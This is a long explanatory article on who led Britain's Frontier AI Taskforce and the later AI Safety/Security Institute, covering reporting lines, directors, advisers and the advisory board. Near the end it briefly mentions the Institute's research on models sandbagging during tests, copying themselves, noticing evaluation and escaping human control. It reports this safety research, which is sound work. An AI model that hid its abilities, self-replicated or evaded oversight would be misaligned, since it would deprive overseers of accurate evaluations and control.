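# Who ran the UK Frontier AI Taskforce: its director, technical leaders and officials

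## What the Taskforce was and to whom it answered

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small team inside the British government that tested the most capable AI systems for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with the misuse of biology. It had that name for only eight weeks in the autumn of 2023, but existed for about half a year including its time as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Its successor, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), continues the same work with a far larger staff. The chair, technology investor Ian Hogarth, was the Taskforce's public face. A director from the civil service, researchers from universities and AI companies, and a few officials and advisers worked under or alongside him. How much they could decide depended on whom they answered to, which the government only partly disclosed.

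### From taskforce to institute

Ministers first mentioned the Taskforce in March 2023, in a review of foreign and security policy, and committed an initial £100 million to it on 24 April. They wanted Britain to have its own capability in foundation models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data and usable for many different tasks; ChatGPT runs on one. They also wanted public services and businesses to adopt these models. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* contains fairly little about danger and mentions safety mainly as a condition of trust. The money would pay for infrastructure and for public services' purchases. Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research funding agency, advised the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary on the project while they looked for a chair.

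Hogarth's appointment began on 12 June, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Taskforce. Six days later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* showed that the emphasis had moved to safety research, with a global summit on AI safety due that autumn. On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name in its first progress report and described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI.

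Sunak announced the Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October, and the government launched it at the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Taskforce became the Institute at once, with Hogarth still as chair and the research team as its core. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the Institute took over the safety research and testing, while DSIT kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. These last two had been the Taskforce's main aims in April. The Institute was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute* entry in its online list of public bodies places the Institute under DSIT and ends on 14 February 2025, when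 it was renamed the AI Security Institute.

### The posts and grades

Several of the job titles here mean something different in government than in companies. The chair of a body like the Taskforce usually comes from outside the civil service, sets the body's direction, represents it in public and deals with ministers. The director is a career official or someone hired into an official's post. "Director" is also a civil service grade, for a senior official who runs a directorate with staff and a budget. A director general ranks one step higher and usually runs several directorates. The Permanent Secretary is the department's most senior official. DSIT's staff chart for November 2024 shows two directors general reporting to the Permanent Secretary, Sarah Munby, who is one pay band above them (DSIT, 2024). The Secretary of State, a politician, is above all of them.

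The Permanent Secretary is normally the department's Accounting Officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending and must be able to defend it as lawful, proper and good value. If a minister insists on spending that the Accounting Officer cannot defend, the Accounting Officer asks for a written direction, and the minister then takes responsibility for the spending.

An adviser gives advice to a minister or the Prime Minister and does not manage staff or money in that role. A research director, in the Taskforce and the Institute, is a senior scientist who leads a line of research, which is a different post from the director's.

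### The published lines

In April 2023 ministers promised that the Taskforce would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. In June they said its chair would do the same. The fullest account, a background paragraph at the end of the September progress report, was much more departmental in tone.

According to that paragraph, the Frontier AI Taskforce was functionally part of DSIT. The Permanent Secretary was its Accounting Officer, and DSIT's ministers were accountable to Parliament for it. Its spending was included in DSIT's annual report and accounts, and the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, applied the same controls to it as to the rest of the department's spending. Appointments were subject to DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy and the usual rules on jobs taken after leaving government. Hogarth, as chair, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary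 of State.

Spending therefore went through DSIT for approval, while the chair could advise the Prime Minister. Suppose that in October 2023 the Taskforce's researchers need several million pounds' worth of computing time to test a new model. They ask the director, whose officials write a business case. Someone to whom the Permanent Secretary has delegated spending of that size approves it, or she decides herself if the sum is too large. Above a certain limit, the Treasury must also agree. The cost then appears in DSIT's accounts, and a DSIT minister answers any questions about it from members of Parliament. Hogarth may tell the Prime Minister that he wants the purchase, but nothing in the published rules lets him approve it as chair.

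Suppose the same researchers, on machines they already have, find that the model gives real help to someone attacking a computer network. They tell the director and the chair, and the chair can take the finding to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State that afternoon. The Permanent Secretary would no doubt hear of it, but the chair does not need her approval first.

At least one large computing purchase reached Munby, the Permanent Secretary, personally, though it was not a Taskforce purchase. The UK government's list of senior officials' meetings shows that Munby met the University of Bristol on 13 October 2023 about procuring Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for AI researchers generally. DSIT promised the Institute priority access to the national computing resource that included Isambard-AI. For its more immediate needs, the Taskforce worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street,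 the Prime Minister's office.

### "A start-up inside government"

Hogarth opened the progress report by calling the Taskforce "a start-up inside government", while the background paragraph at the end describes it as playing "by the same rules as the rest of government". Both descriptions can be true, depending on what the first one refers to.

The Taskforce hired quickly. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of it. Eleven weeks later, by Hogarth's count, the team had more than fifty years between them. Total years of experience is a generous measure of a team, but the growth was real. The leading AI companies had also promised the Taskforce deep access to their models, and its chair reported to the Prime Minister, which is rare for a government team of that size.

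The Taskforce had no separate accounts, spent under Treasury controls and appointed people under departmental rules, whereas the founders of a start-up control their own bank account and hire on their own terms. The UK government had promised something looser in June, when it offered the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Authority can be delegated under departmental rules, and Accounting Officers routinely delegate spending. The Taskforce's freedom depended on how much they delegated and to whom, but neither the June announcement nor the September paragraph gives a figure, so it is unclear whether that freedom was unusual.

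The tension continued after the Taskforce ended. In the spring of 2026 the AI Safety Institute, using its old name in the job advertisement, sought a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* who would be at ease with Treasury processes in the morning and with research engineers in the afternoon. That probably describes the organisation more accurately than the slogan does.

### The lines left open

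Neither the progress report nor the November policy paper names the person the director reported to. The progress report introduces Oliver Ilott as director and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as research director, but does not name a superior for either. If Ilott reported to Hogarth, the chair had some control over staff and budget that the formal rules do not show. If he reported to a director general, the Taskforce had two heads, one for direction and one for management, whose reporting lines joined only at the Secretary of State. Gal, too, could have reported to either Hogarth or a director general.

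The department's staff charts may show to whom the Taskforce answered. DSIT has published them in its own name since 6 November 2023, four days after the Institute's launch, and the first one may still reflect the Taskforce's last weeks. Its table of senior posts includes a column for the post to which each official reports. But the charts cover only people on DSIT's payroll and name only senior civil servants, so they could easily omit a director newly arrived from Downing Street or a professor who kept a university post.

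Later documents point to an ordinary hierarchy. According to DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, Ilott, who was appointed to that post in August 2025, was responsible for the Institute. The 2026 operations advertisement placed the Institute in a director general's group and had the new deputy director report to "AISI Director / CTO", which could mean the director, the chief technology officer or both. In the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead*, an advertisement from August 2026, the head of a research team reports to the deputy director of the Research Unit.

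If the Taskforce worked the same way, Ilott answered to a director general, who answered to Munby. That is the most likely arrangement, but it is a guess, because departments make exceptions for tiny new units that have the Prime Minister's attention. There is even less evidence about the technical leaders. When Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI Adviser* (2025) gave her a direct line to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State in the new role, but did not state whom she answered to in the older one.

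### The reorganisation of July 2026

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and began to break up DSIT within a week. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, other departments would take over DSIT's functions. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, would take responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the Institute. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combined Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, and put a new AI Taskforce inside it.

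The AI Taskforce of 2026 is a different body from the one of 2023, and its remit is closer to what ministers announced in April 2023 than to what Hogarth's team became. Its task is to transform public services and raise growth, and like the body announced in 2023, it is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), published on 24 July, named Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, as its chair, reporting directly to the Prime Minister. It said the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would lead the taskforce and attend Cabinet. The taskforce itself reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. The 2023 documents did not name an official above the team in this way. In August Ilott took charge of the new body as a director general, as Civil Service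 World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported, presumably to manage it while Narayan leads it politically.

Ball (2026) argued in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the changes had left AI policy more fragmented than any other part of technology policy, with parts in the business department, the culture department and the centre of government. Ball also questioned how much of it the AI minister would oversee day to day. The change was simpler for the Institute itself, which moved closer to the Prime Minister.

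The AI Security Institute's transfer from DSIT to the Cabinet Office may have been unfinished in November 2026. The July announcements said that responsibility for the Institute "will move" but gave no date, and a consultant who works with the government told Ball that month not to expect much work to get done before September or October. In November the Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, though the website may have been out of date, and DSIT was still issuing staff charts. The Cabinet Office was already acting as the parent department in one respect, as its *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) made Leung's new post public in September.

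The warning route was used at the end of that month. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its chief strategy officer, wrote that they believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Downing Street published the letter the next day, and Burnham quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In 2023 the only published line from the Taskforce's leadership to the Prime Minister had run through the chair. This letter came from the people who managed the Institute, and the web page on which they posted it still had DSIT's name at the foot.

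## The officials and advisers who set it up

Before Hogarth arrived in June 2023, Clifford and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student who had joined DSIT that April, were helping ministers with the Taskforce. Henry de Zoete advised the Prime Minister on AI for part of 2023 and 2024. Career officials ran parts of the team, and Hogarth announced an advisory board in September. Journalists and later employers have credited several of these people with founding or setting up the Institute, though most of them had no formal power to hire or spend money.

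### Who could decide what

As an adviser, Rajkumar got his influence from one politician, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State. He could urge her to pay for a computer and draft the case for it, but he could not approve the money himself. Many people who work closely with a minister are special advisers, political appointees who leave when the minister does. They are not allowed to authorise spending or manage permanent civil servants. Rajkumar and de Zoete were civil servants, so these restrictions did not apply to them, but their job was still to advise.

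A career official in the team, such as Nate Burnikell, its Head of Safety, could manage staff, decide what they worked on from week to week and spend up to the department's limit. He could not change the Taskforce's aims or overrule its director. Members of the advisory board had the least formal power, and the team could run a planned test even if one of them told Hogarth it was pointless.

### Nitarshan Rajkumar

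Rajkumar studied computer science at Waterloo, worked as a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and took a master's degree at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Some of his research there was on measuring what large language models can do, which is close to the Taskforce's later work. He then began a PhD at Cambridge. The Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* lists Ferenc Huszár and David Krueger as his supervisors. Donelan recruited him to DSIT in April 2023, and he paused the PhD to take the job.

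He was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth arrived two months later, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that September. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth made the broader claim that the department had had just one AI researcher. The September claim is narrower and so safer to repeat.

In July 2023, two months before Hogarth announced that the Taskforce had a director, he and Rajkumar were recruiting for it together. Rajkumar was a minister's adviser, and this work would normally fall to a team's managers. One candidate told them that they might get some good people but would perhaps never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, a well-known safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Hogarth told the story in the UK government's third progress report, in February 2024, because Irving had just agreed to join.

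Sources describe Rajkumar's role differently. Hogarth called him Donelan's "advisor" in February 2024 and her "AI Policy Advisor" in May. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* calls him a "Senior Policy Adviser" who "co-founded" the Institute, and SCAI's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* (2025), a contributor page for a conference in Singapore, uses nearly the same wording. When he left the civil service in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) called him a "co-creator" of the Institute in its headline and one of the Institute's founding members in its text.

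The official reports support part of this. They show that Rajkumar was there first, "materially influenced" the government's investments in AI safety and helped to hire the early team. They do not call him a founder. The February 2024 report attributes the decision to turn the Taskforce into a permanent institute to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, and both 2024 reports describe Rajkumar as Donelan's adviser, not as a member of the Institute's staff. So "founding member" is probably the loosest of the titles. "Co-founder" is fair if it means someone whose work the Institute depended on at the start. Hogarth, who was in a position to know, said in a farewell message that Rajkumar "did an extraordinary amount" to make it happen, although such messages are usually generous.

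The dates also do not quite fit. Rajkumar wrote on leaving that he had spent two years creating the Institute, the summit and the AI Research Resource (the government's pool of computing power for researchers), but April 2023 to August 2024 is sixteen months. UKTN reported that he had also advised DSIT's predecessor, which would have been before February 2023, so he may have done some earlier work alongside the PhD.

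Rajkumar's next public role was with the European Union. By January 2025 he was a vice-chair of one of the four working groups drafting its code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The group's chair was Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila and a member of the Taskforce's advisory board. Rajkumar also became a visiting fellow at Oxford, and in April 2025 he was finishing his PhD.

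### Henry de Zoete and Matt Clifford

Before he became Sunak's AI adviser, De Zoete had been a special adviser to the education secretary Michael Gove and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. He had also founded or led companies that helped consumers save money, the first of them before that campaign. He was a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office's board from 2020. His post as Sunak's adviser was a civil service position, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). He left it in July 2024, the month Sunak lost the general election.

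According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he led Britain's approach to AI in that post, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the Institute, and was joint lead negotiator for the next summit, in Seoul. That is a large claim for an adviser, given that Hogarth was building the team, Clifford and a colleague were preparing the summit, and Donelan was the minister in charge. De Zoete could still have led in practice, because officials in Downing Street tend to assume that the Prime Minister's adviser speaks for the Prime Minister. But there is less evidence for his role than for Rajkumar's. Hogarth's progress reports of September 2023, February 2024 and May 2024 do not mention de Zoete, and the fullest description of his role comes from a university that gave him a fellowship.

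He returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment at DSIT, five months before he became the Institute's director. DSIT told Trendall that the appointment had followed the recruitment rules, but would not give his hours, salary or grade, or say whether it had advertised the job.

On 10 August 2023 the government made Clifford and Jonathan Black the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit. Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had prepared G7 and G20 summits. According to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, their task was to bring countries, companies and experts towards a shared approach to the risks of AI. In September Clifford also became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. He remained chair of the research funding agency throughout, and the government said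 the summit role was separate from that post.

None of this put him in charge of the Taskforce's staff or budget. On 8 November 2023 he told MPs that his appointment was for the summit only and would end that Friday (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He also said that nine companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but that the agreement was not law and they could in theory withdraw from it the next day. When an MP asked why he was not going to work for the Institute, he said that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders".

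Emran Mian, DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms, sat next to him and answered the committee's questions about money. Mian said that the Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding it at that level until the end of the decade. He also answered questions about its recruitment. If the director did report to a director general, it was most likely Mian.

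Clifford soon returned to government as AI adviser to Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer. He left for personal reasons at the end of July 2025, and Jade Leung replaced him (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

### Nate Burnikell

Burnikell is the career official of the group. He entered the civil service through an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds and then its graduate scheme, the Fast Stream. He worked in the Covid-19 taskforce run jointly by Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, in a supply chain unit, and in the team that set up Homes for Ukraine, which found British hosts for refugees. Like the Taskforce, these were urgent projects that the government had to staff quickly.

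Nate Burnikell was Head of Safety when it was still the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to his UK government biography. The title suggests that safety was then one part of the work among several, as it was in ministers' plans of April 2023. He stayed on as deputy director of the Institute's Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams. His biography lists no earlier research post, so he was a generalist official managing specialists, which is common in the civil service.

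In August 2026 he became Chief Strategy Officer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) described him as a long-standing policy adviser joining the organisation from DSIT. But according to his official biography, he had already been at the organisation for at least three years, longer than almost anyone else in its leadership.

### The advisory board

Hogarth announced the first seven members in September 2023.

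| Member | Background | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI research | Professor at the Université de Montréal; winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize |
| Paul Christiano | AI research | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC); formerly at OpenAI |
| Anne Keast-Butler | National security | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Matt Collins | National security | Deputy national security adviser |
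| Alex van Someren | National security | Chief scientific adviser for national security; formerly a technology investor |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Medicine | Family doctor; chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford | Technology investment | Vice-chair of the board; joint summit representative |

The board included the head of GCHQ, but it was not part of any line of command. Nobody in the team reported to it, and it had no budget. If the Taskforce had wanted GCHQ's specialists to check a test of hacking skills in October 2023, Keast-Butler could have lent them because she ran GCHQ. Her seat on the board would have given her a reason to know about the request, but no power to order the test, stop it or publish the result. Stokes-Lampard, who ran no government agency, could only have given her opinion.

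The board helped the government make contacts. Mian told the MPs that officials "got to know" Bengio through it, and the government then persuaded him to chair an international report on the science of AI safety. Rajkumar had already studied at Bengio's institute. The board continued after the Taskforce ended, and in mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed an advisory board with Bengio on it.

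### The charge of a narrow circle

When Hogarth announced the board, he praised its "diverse expertise" in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, thought the board was far from diverse. It argued this in October 2023, just before the summit, in its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) and in an article based on the same investigation, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023).

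The argument is that the people around the Taskforce had ties either to the AI companies or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on extreme risks from AI. Both groups, on this view, had reasons to talk about a future catastrophe. The companies' reason was that it drew attention away from the harm their products were already doing, such as bias and disinformation. The government never explained how it had selected its advisers, so the public could not tell whether the focus on extreme risks came from the evidence or from the choice of advisers.

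Some of these people's outside ties are awkward for the government. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's company, and the Taskforce was to test Google DeepMind's models. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and DSIT did not answer when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in it. He was also advising the Taskforce while one of its first partners was the evaluations team at his own organisation, ARC, which he had co-founded. Krueger, one of the two academics named as working with the Taskforce's researchers, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism. Byline Times wrote that he received it "personally", though grants to academics usually pay for a laboratory's research.

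The Citizens could also have pointed out that Krueger had studied under Bengio, and that Rajkumar, the department's only frontier researcher, had come from Bengio's institute and was Krueger's doctoral student. Three people in a very small group therefore had close academic ties. This may only reflect how few researchers worked on the subject in 2023, but people in a small field also share assumptions.

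The charge is weaker against the board as a whole. Four of the board's seven members, Keast-Butler, Collins, van Someren and Stokes-Lampard, were not from the AI industry or effective altruism, and The Citizens did not discuss them. Events that summer also weaken the claim that the companies had captured the Taskforce. British negotiators asked the leading companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The companies refused and the government dropped the request. Officials concluded that it was more important to keep the companies friendly. That looks more like dependence on the companies than shared beliefs, and replacing the advisers would not have changed it. The complaint about who was missing is stronger, since none of the seven members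 was there as an expert on discrimination, employment or consumer harm.

DSIT did not respond to Byline Times. Clifford and Mian came closest to replying when they appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit. Mian said that the split between people worried about present harms and people worried about existential ones had been "massively oversold", and pointed to the published list of civil society groups that had attended. Clifford acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and said that he counted bias as a safety risk. The Institute's researchers had shown the summit a model that gave less ambitious advice when given cues that the person asking was working class.

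Those answers defend the agenda, but The Citizens had also asked how the government picked the members and handled their outside interests. The only information on this was a sentence in the September progress report about DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy. Byline Times asked the department what this meant in practice and got no answer.

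## The director: Oliver Ilott and his successors

The director ran the Taskforce's staff, while Hogarth, the chair, set its direction and spoke for it in public. The first director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who helped the Taskforce mainly by knowing how to get things done inside government.

The same conflict-of-interest rules covered Hogarth and Ilott, but a career official like Ilott seldom has a portfolio of technology companies to declare, as Hogarth did. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Munby (2023) told a House of Lords committee that she had gone through Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings with him in detail. They had signed a joint statement of the agreed measures, which she declined to publish because it was commercially sensitive.

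The fullest description of the director's work is in the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026. It describes a director who leads on policy, national security and operations, which includes advising ministers, dealing with other governments and AI companies, and looking after the organisation's money and security. By then the Institute had about 200 staff and, according to its *About* page, £66 million a year. Ilott's job in 2023 was probably narrower, because the team was tiny and Hogarth, not Ilott, reported to the Prime Minister.

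### From Downing Street to the Taskforce

Hogarth announced Ilott's appointment on 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit. Ilott came from 10 Downing Street, where he was Deputy Principal Private Secretary and led the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office.

A private office is the small group of civil servants who work alongside a minister. They choose which papers the minister sees and in what order, sit in on meetings, record the minister's decisions and chase departments until they act on them. The Principal Private Secretary runs the Prime Minister's private office, with a deputy for domestic affairs. The deputy learns who in the Treasury can release money, how long an approval takes and how to word a successful request, and can usually get a reply from departments.

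Most of the Taskforce's new researchers came from universities, AI companies and non-profits, and Hogarth admitted he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'". The team needed staff, contracts and computing within weeks, under the department's ordinary rules. In the Taskforce's progress report, Hogarth praised Ilott's ability to recruit and shape teams, and thanked the Prime Minister for letting him leave to join it.

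Ilott had previously worked on subjects other than AI. He started out as a researcher at the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how British government works. From 2017 to 2020 he worked on Brexit as a civil servant, leading teams on the negotiations and legislation for leaving the European Union. He then ran the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

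Short biographies of Ilott differ about his career. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*, he "ran the Prime Minister's private office" and was a Brexit negotiator. According to his government biography, also titled *Ollie Ilott*, he led that office's domestic affairs team and "worked on Brexit". The government version is safer to rely on because it matches what Hogarth wrote when he announced the appointment.

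Hogarth also credited Ilott with "'General Groves' energy". Leslie Groves was the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. He was not a physicist, and had previously overseen the construction of the Pentagon. He obtained the land, factories and uranium, and picked J. Robert Oppenheimer to lead the laboratory that designed the bomb. Hogarth presumably meant that Ilott cleared obstacles out of the scientists' way. The comparison is limited, because Groves was Oppenheimer's superior and could claim scarce materials ahead of almost every other wartime project, whereas Ilott worked under Treasury controls and may not have been the superior of Yarin Gal, the research director.

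Who managed the team before Ilott is less clear. The most likely person is Sam Cannicott, a deputy director at DSIT who led the Office for AI, the unit in charge of AI policy. According to *Sam Cannicott*, a profile from around spring 2023 by the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge body that connects officials with academics, his team was working on setting up the Taskforce. The team was also responsible for AI regulation and a scheme for trying out new AI products with regulators. The profile gives Cannicott no title in the Taskforce. Ilott may have started before Hogarth announced him, but for much of the summer of 2023 the Taskforce probably had a chair and no full-time director.

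### The Institute's first year

Ilott stayed on as director when the Taskforce became the Institute. In November 2024, he and Leung, its chief technology officer, described in *Our First Year* what the Institute had built since the change.

The Institute had tested 16 models, some with the cooperation of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It examined whether a model could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological misuse, whether it could act autonomously, how strong its safeguards were and how it affected society. For a quick assessment, staff ran automated tests with hundreds of questions. Specialists in a particular threat then worked through realistic scenarios with the model. In a third kind of test, the Institute gave a model to novices or computer science undergraduates and measured whether it helped them complete a potentially harmful task, much as researchers measure whether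 a drug works in a medical trial.

The Institute never certified a model as safe, and it withheld some results because they contained sensitive material. It released Inspect, its software for running tests, which other governments and some AI developers had begun to use.

Much of the rest was diplomacy. The Institute provided the staff for Bengio's international report on AI safety and ran joint tests with its American counterpart. At the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted in May 2024, 16 companies committed to identifying and managing the risks of their models. Ten similar institutes had formed a network that was about to meet for the first time. Leung probably contributed more to the tests, and Ilott and the officials under him more to the agreements, though Ilott and Leung did not divide the credit themselves.

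The review, which is the leadership's own account, is limited evidence of what the Institute achieved. The number of models tested does not show how good the tests were, and Ilott and Leung gave no example of a company changing a model because of the Institute's findings.

They also reported that the government planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing, meaning an act of Parliament would establish it and define its powers. They called this critical to its "power and independence". Two years later, the AI Security Institute's home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT. Ilott's successors therefore took over a unit that ministers could move or reorganise by announcement, as Burnham did in July 2026.

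### Whether Ilott stopped leading the Institute

In August 2025 Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI. In September Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, succeeded him at the Institute as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described Beaumont as "replacing" Ilott, but the government listed the Institute among both men's responsibilities, in *Ollie Ilott* and in Beaumont's official biography, *Adam Beaumont*.

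Both entries can be correct, because the two men were responsible for the Institute at different levels. The director manages the staff and decides what goes to ministers. The director general weighs the Institute's needs against those of other teams and has to explain to the Permanent Secretary if something goes badly wrong. When Ilott moved from director to director general, he stopped managing the Institute directly, which he had done since 2023.

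His other duties support this reading, because they would have left him little time to run a laboratory of 200 people day to day. By June 2026, according to his London Tech Week speaker profile, *Ollie Ilot*, he was responsible for policy on online harms, quantum technology, engineering biology, robotics and AI adoption, as well as "oversight" of the Institute.

Ilott still had power over the Institute. When it advertised for a permanent director that month, he held the information session for prospective applicants, and shortlisted candidates who wanted a private talk with the "vacancy holder" had to write to his office. In the civil service the vacancy holder is usually the new recruit's future manager, so this is good evidence that by 2026 the director answered to the director general.

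His oversight of the Institute probably ended that August, when he left DSIT to lead the AI Taskforce of 2026, as Civil Service World reported.

### Beaumont and the turn to national security

Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. He had led an AI research laboratory, advised on security and defence in London and Washington, and helped lead crisis responses during major terrorist incidents. The Institute confirmed his appointment only after Transformer, a news site about AI policy, asked about it.

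Transformer took the appointment as a sign that the Institute's focus on national security was now settled, and expected closer ties with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called the appointment a step towards security and defence "and away from safety", and said similar institutes around the world were changing in the same way.

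The Institute's turn towards security began before Beaumont arrived. In February 2025, seven months before his arrival and while Ilott was director, DSIT announced the Institute's new name and called the change a "reset" (DSIT, 2025). The head of GCHQ had been on the advisory board since 2023. Beaumont's appointment put someone from the security world in charge of the staff. The emphasis outlasted him, since the 2026 advertisement for his successor listed relations with the national security agencies as one of the job's main duties.

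There is less support for "away from safety". In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) welcomed a "clearer, more focused remit" and described exercises that prepared the security agencies for new AI capabilities. But most of the ten achievements he chose were research or supported it. The Institute had tested more than 30 models. Its researchers had built a test for early signs that a model could copy itself, and had tried out ways to detect sandbagging, when a model hides its abilities during a test. They had also published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, of how AI persuades people. Safety researchers outside government also ask these questions. By June 2026 the Institute had also awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

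A director's end-of-year list of achievements will naturally be favourable, and it does not show what the organisation stopped doing. For example, none of the ten achievements was about bias, which the Institute's researchers had demonstrated at the Bletchley summit. If "safety" includes discrimination, Hersey has a point, although Beaumont had been there only a few months and may have inherited that choice.

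Outside reporting from the following spring fits Beaumont's account fairly well. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the Institute was studying cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of people, and whether models notice that they are being tested. The Institute had recently found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human, who would usually need 20 hours. Beaumont told the reporter that one of his major fears was AI's mimicry of human behaviour. So the Institute had moved closer to the security agencies but kept its research on how AI systems might deceive people or escape their control.

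### De Zoete and the letter from two "Directors"

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 after less than a year, and Henry de Zoete became director. The government expects a director to stay for at least three years, but Ilott stayed for about two.

De Zoete had been an adviser at DSIT since March, but according to his UK government biography he is also a technology entrepreneur who has invested in more than a hundred start-ups. In that respect he is more like Hogarth, the outside chair, than Ilott, the career official, and his background raises the same question about outside interests that Munby had to deal with in 2023.

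The Institute had also planned to change the post. The June advertisement described the director as one of two "equal co-leaders", the other being a Chief Research Officer who would be in charge of the science. The director's post offered between £100,000 and £162,500 a year, while the AI Security Institute's advertisement for the other post, *Chief Research Officer*, offered between £230,000 and £240,000. The new leadership that UKTN reported in August did not include a Chief Research Officer.

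The letter of 29 November was credited differently in different places. The Institute's website attributed it to "AISI's Directors", de Zoete and Burnikell. Downing Street's web page for the letter credited the Institute and named neither man. Burnham also credited only the Institute when he spoke to the parliamentary committee, according to the transcript published by the MP who questioned him (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He quoted a passage on AI companies using AI to build their next models, then set out four principles, the first of which was human control at every level. Giving such warnings is part of the director's job, since the advertisement asked for "clear, timely and authoritative advice" to ministers. It is unclear why Burnikell, whose official title is Chief Strategy Officer, was also presented as a director.

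The most likely reason is his grade. Burnikell was a deputy director until August, and the next grade up is director. If his new post was a promotion, both men held the civil service grade of director, but only de Zoete held the post of director of the Institute.

Burnikell might instead have taken the place that the June advertisements gave to the Chief Research Officer, which would make him a co-leader. That is less likely, because the Institute wanted someone with a significant body of research in frontier AI for that post, and Burnikell is a generalist official with a different title. Or the web page may have used "directors" as companies do, for its most senior people, so the plural is weak evidence that the Institute had two heads. The page also leaves out Hogarth and all the scientists, whose work the warning presumably drew on.

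## The technical leadership: Jade Leung and the research directors

The Taskforce needed scientists to test AI models, and Hogarth hired them from universities, non-profits and AI companies. The best known is Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI and later became the Institute's chief technology officer.

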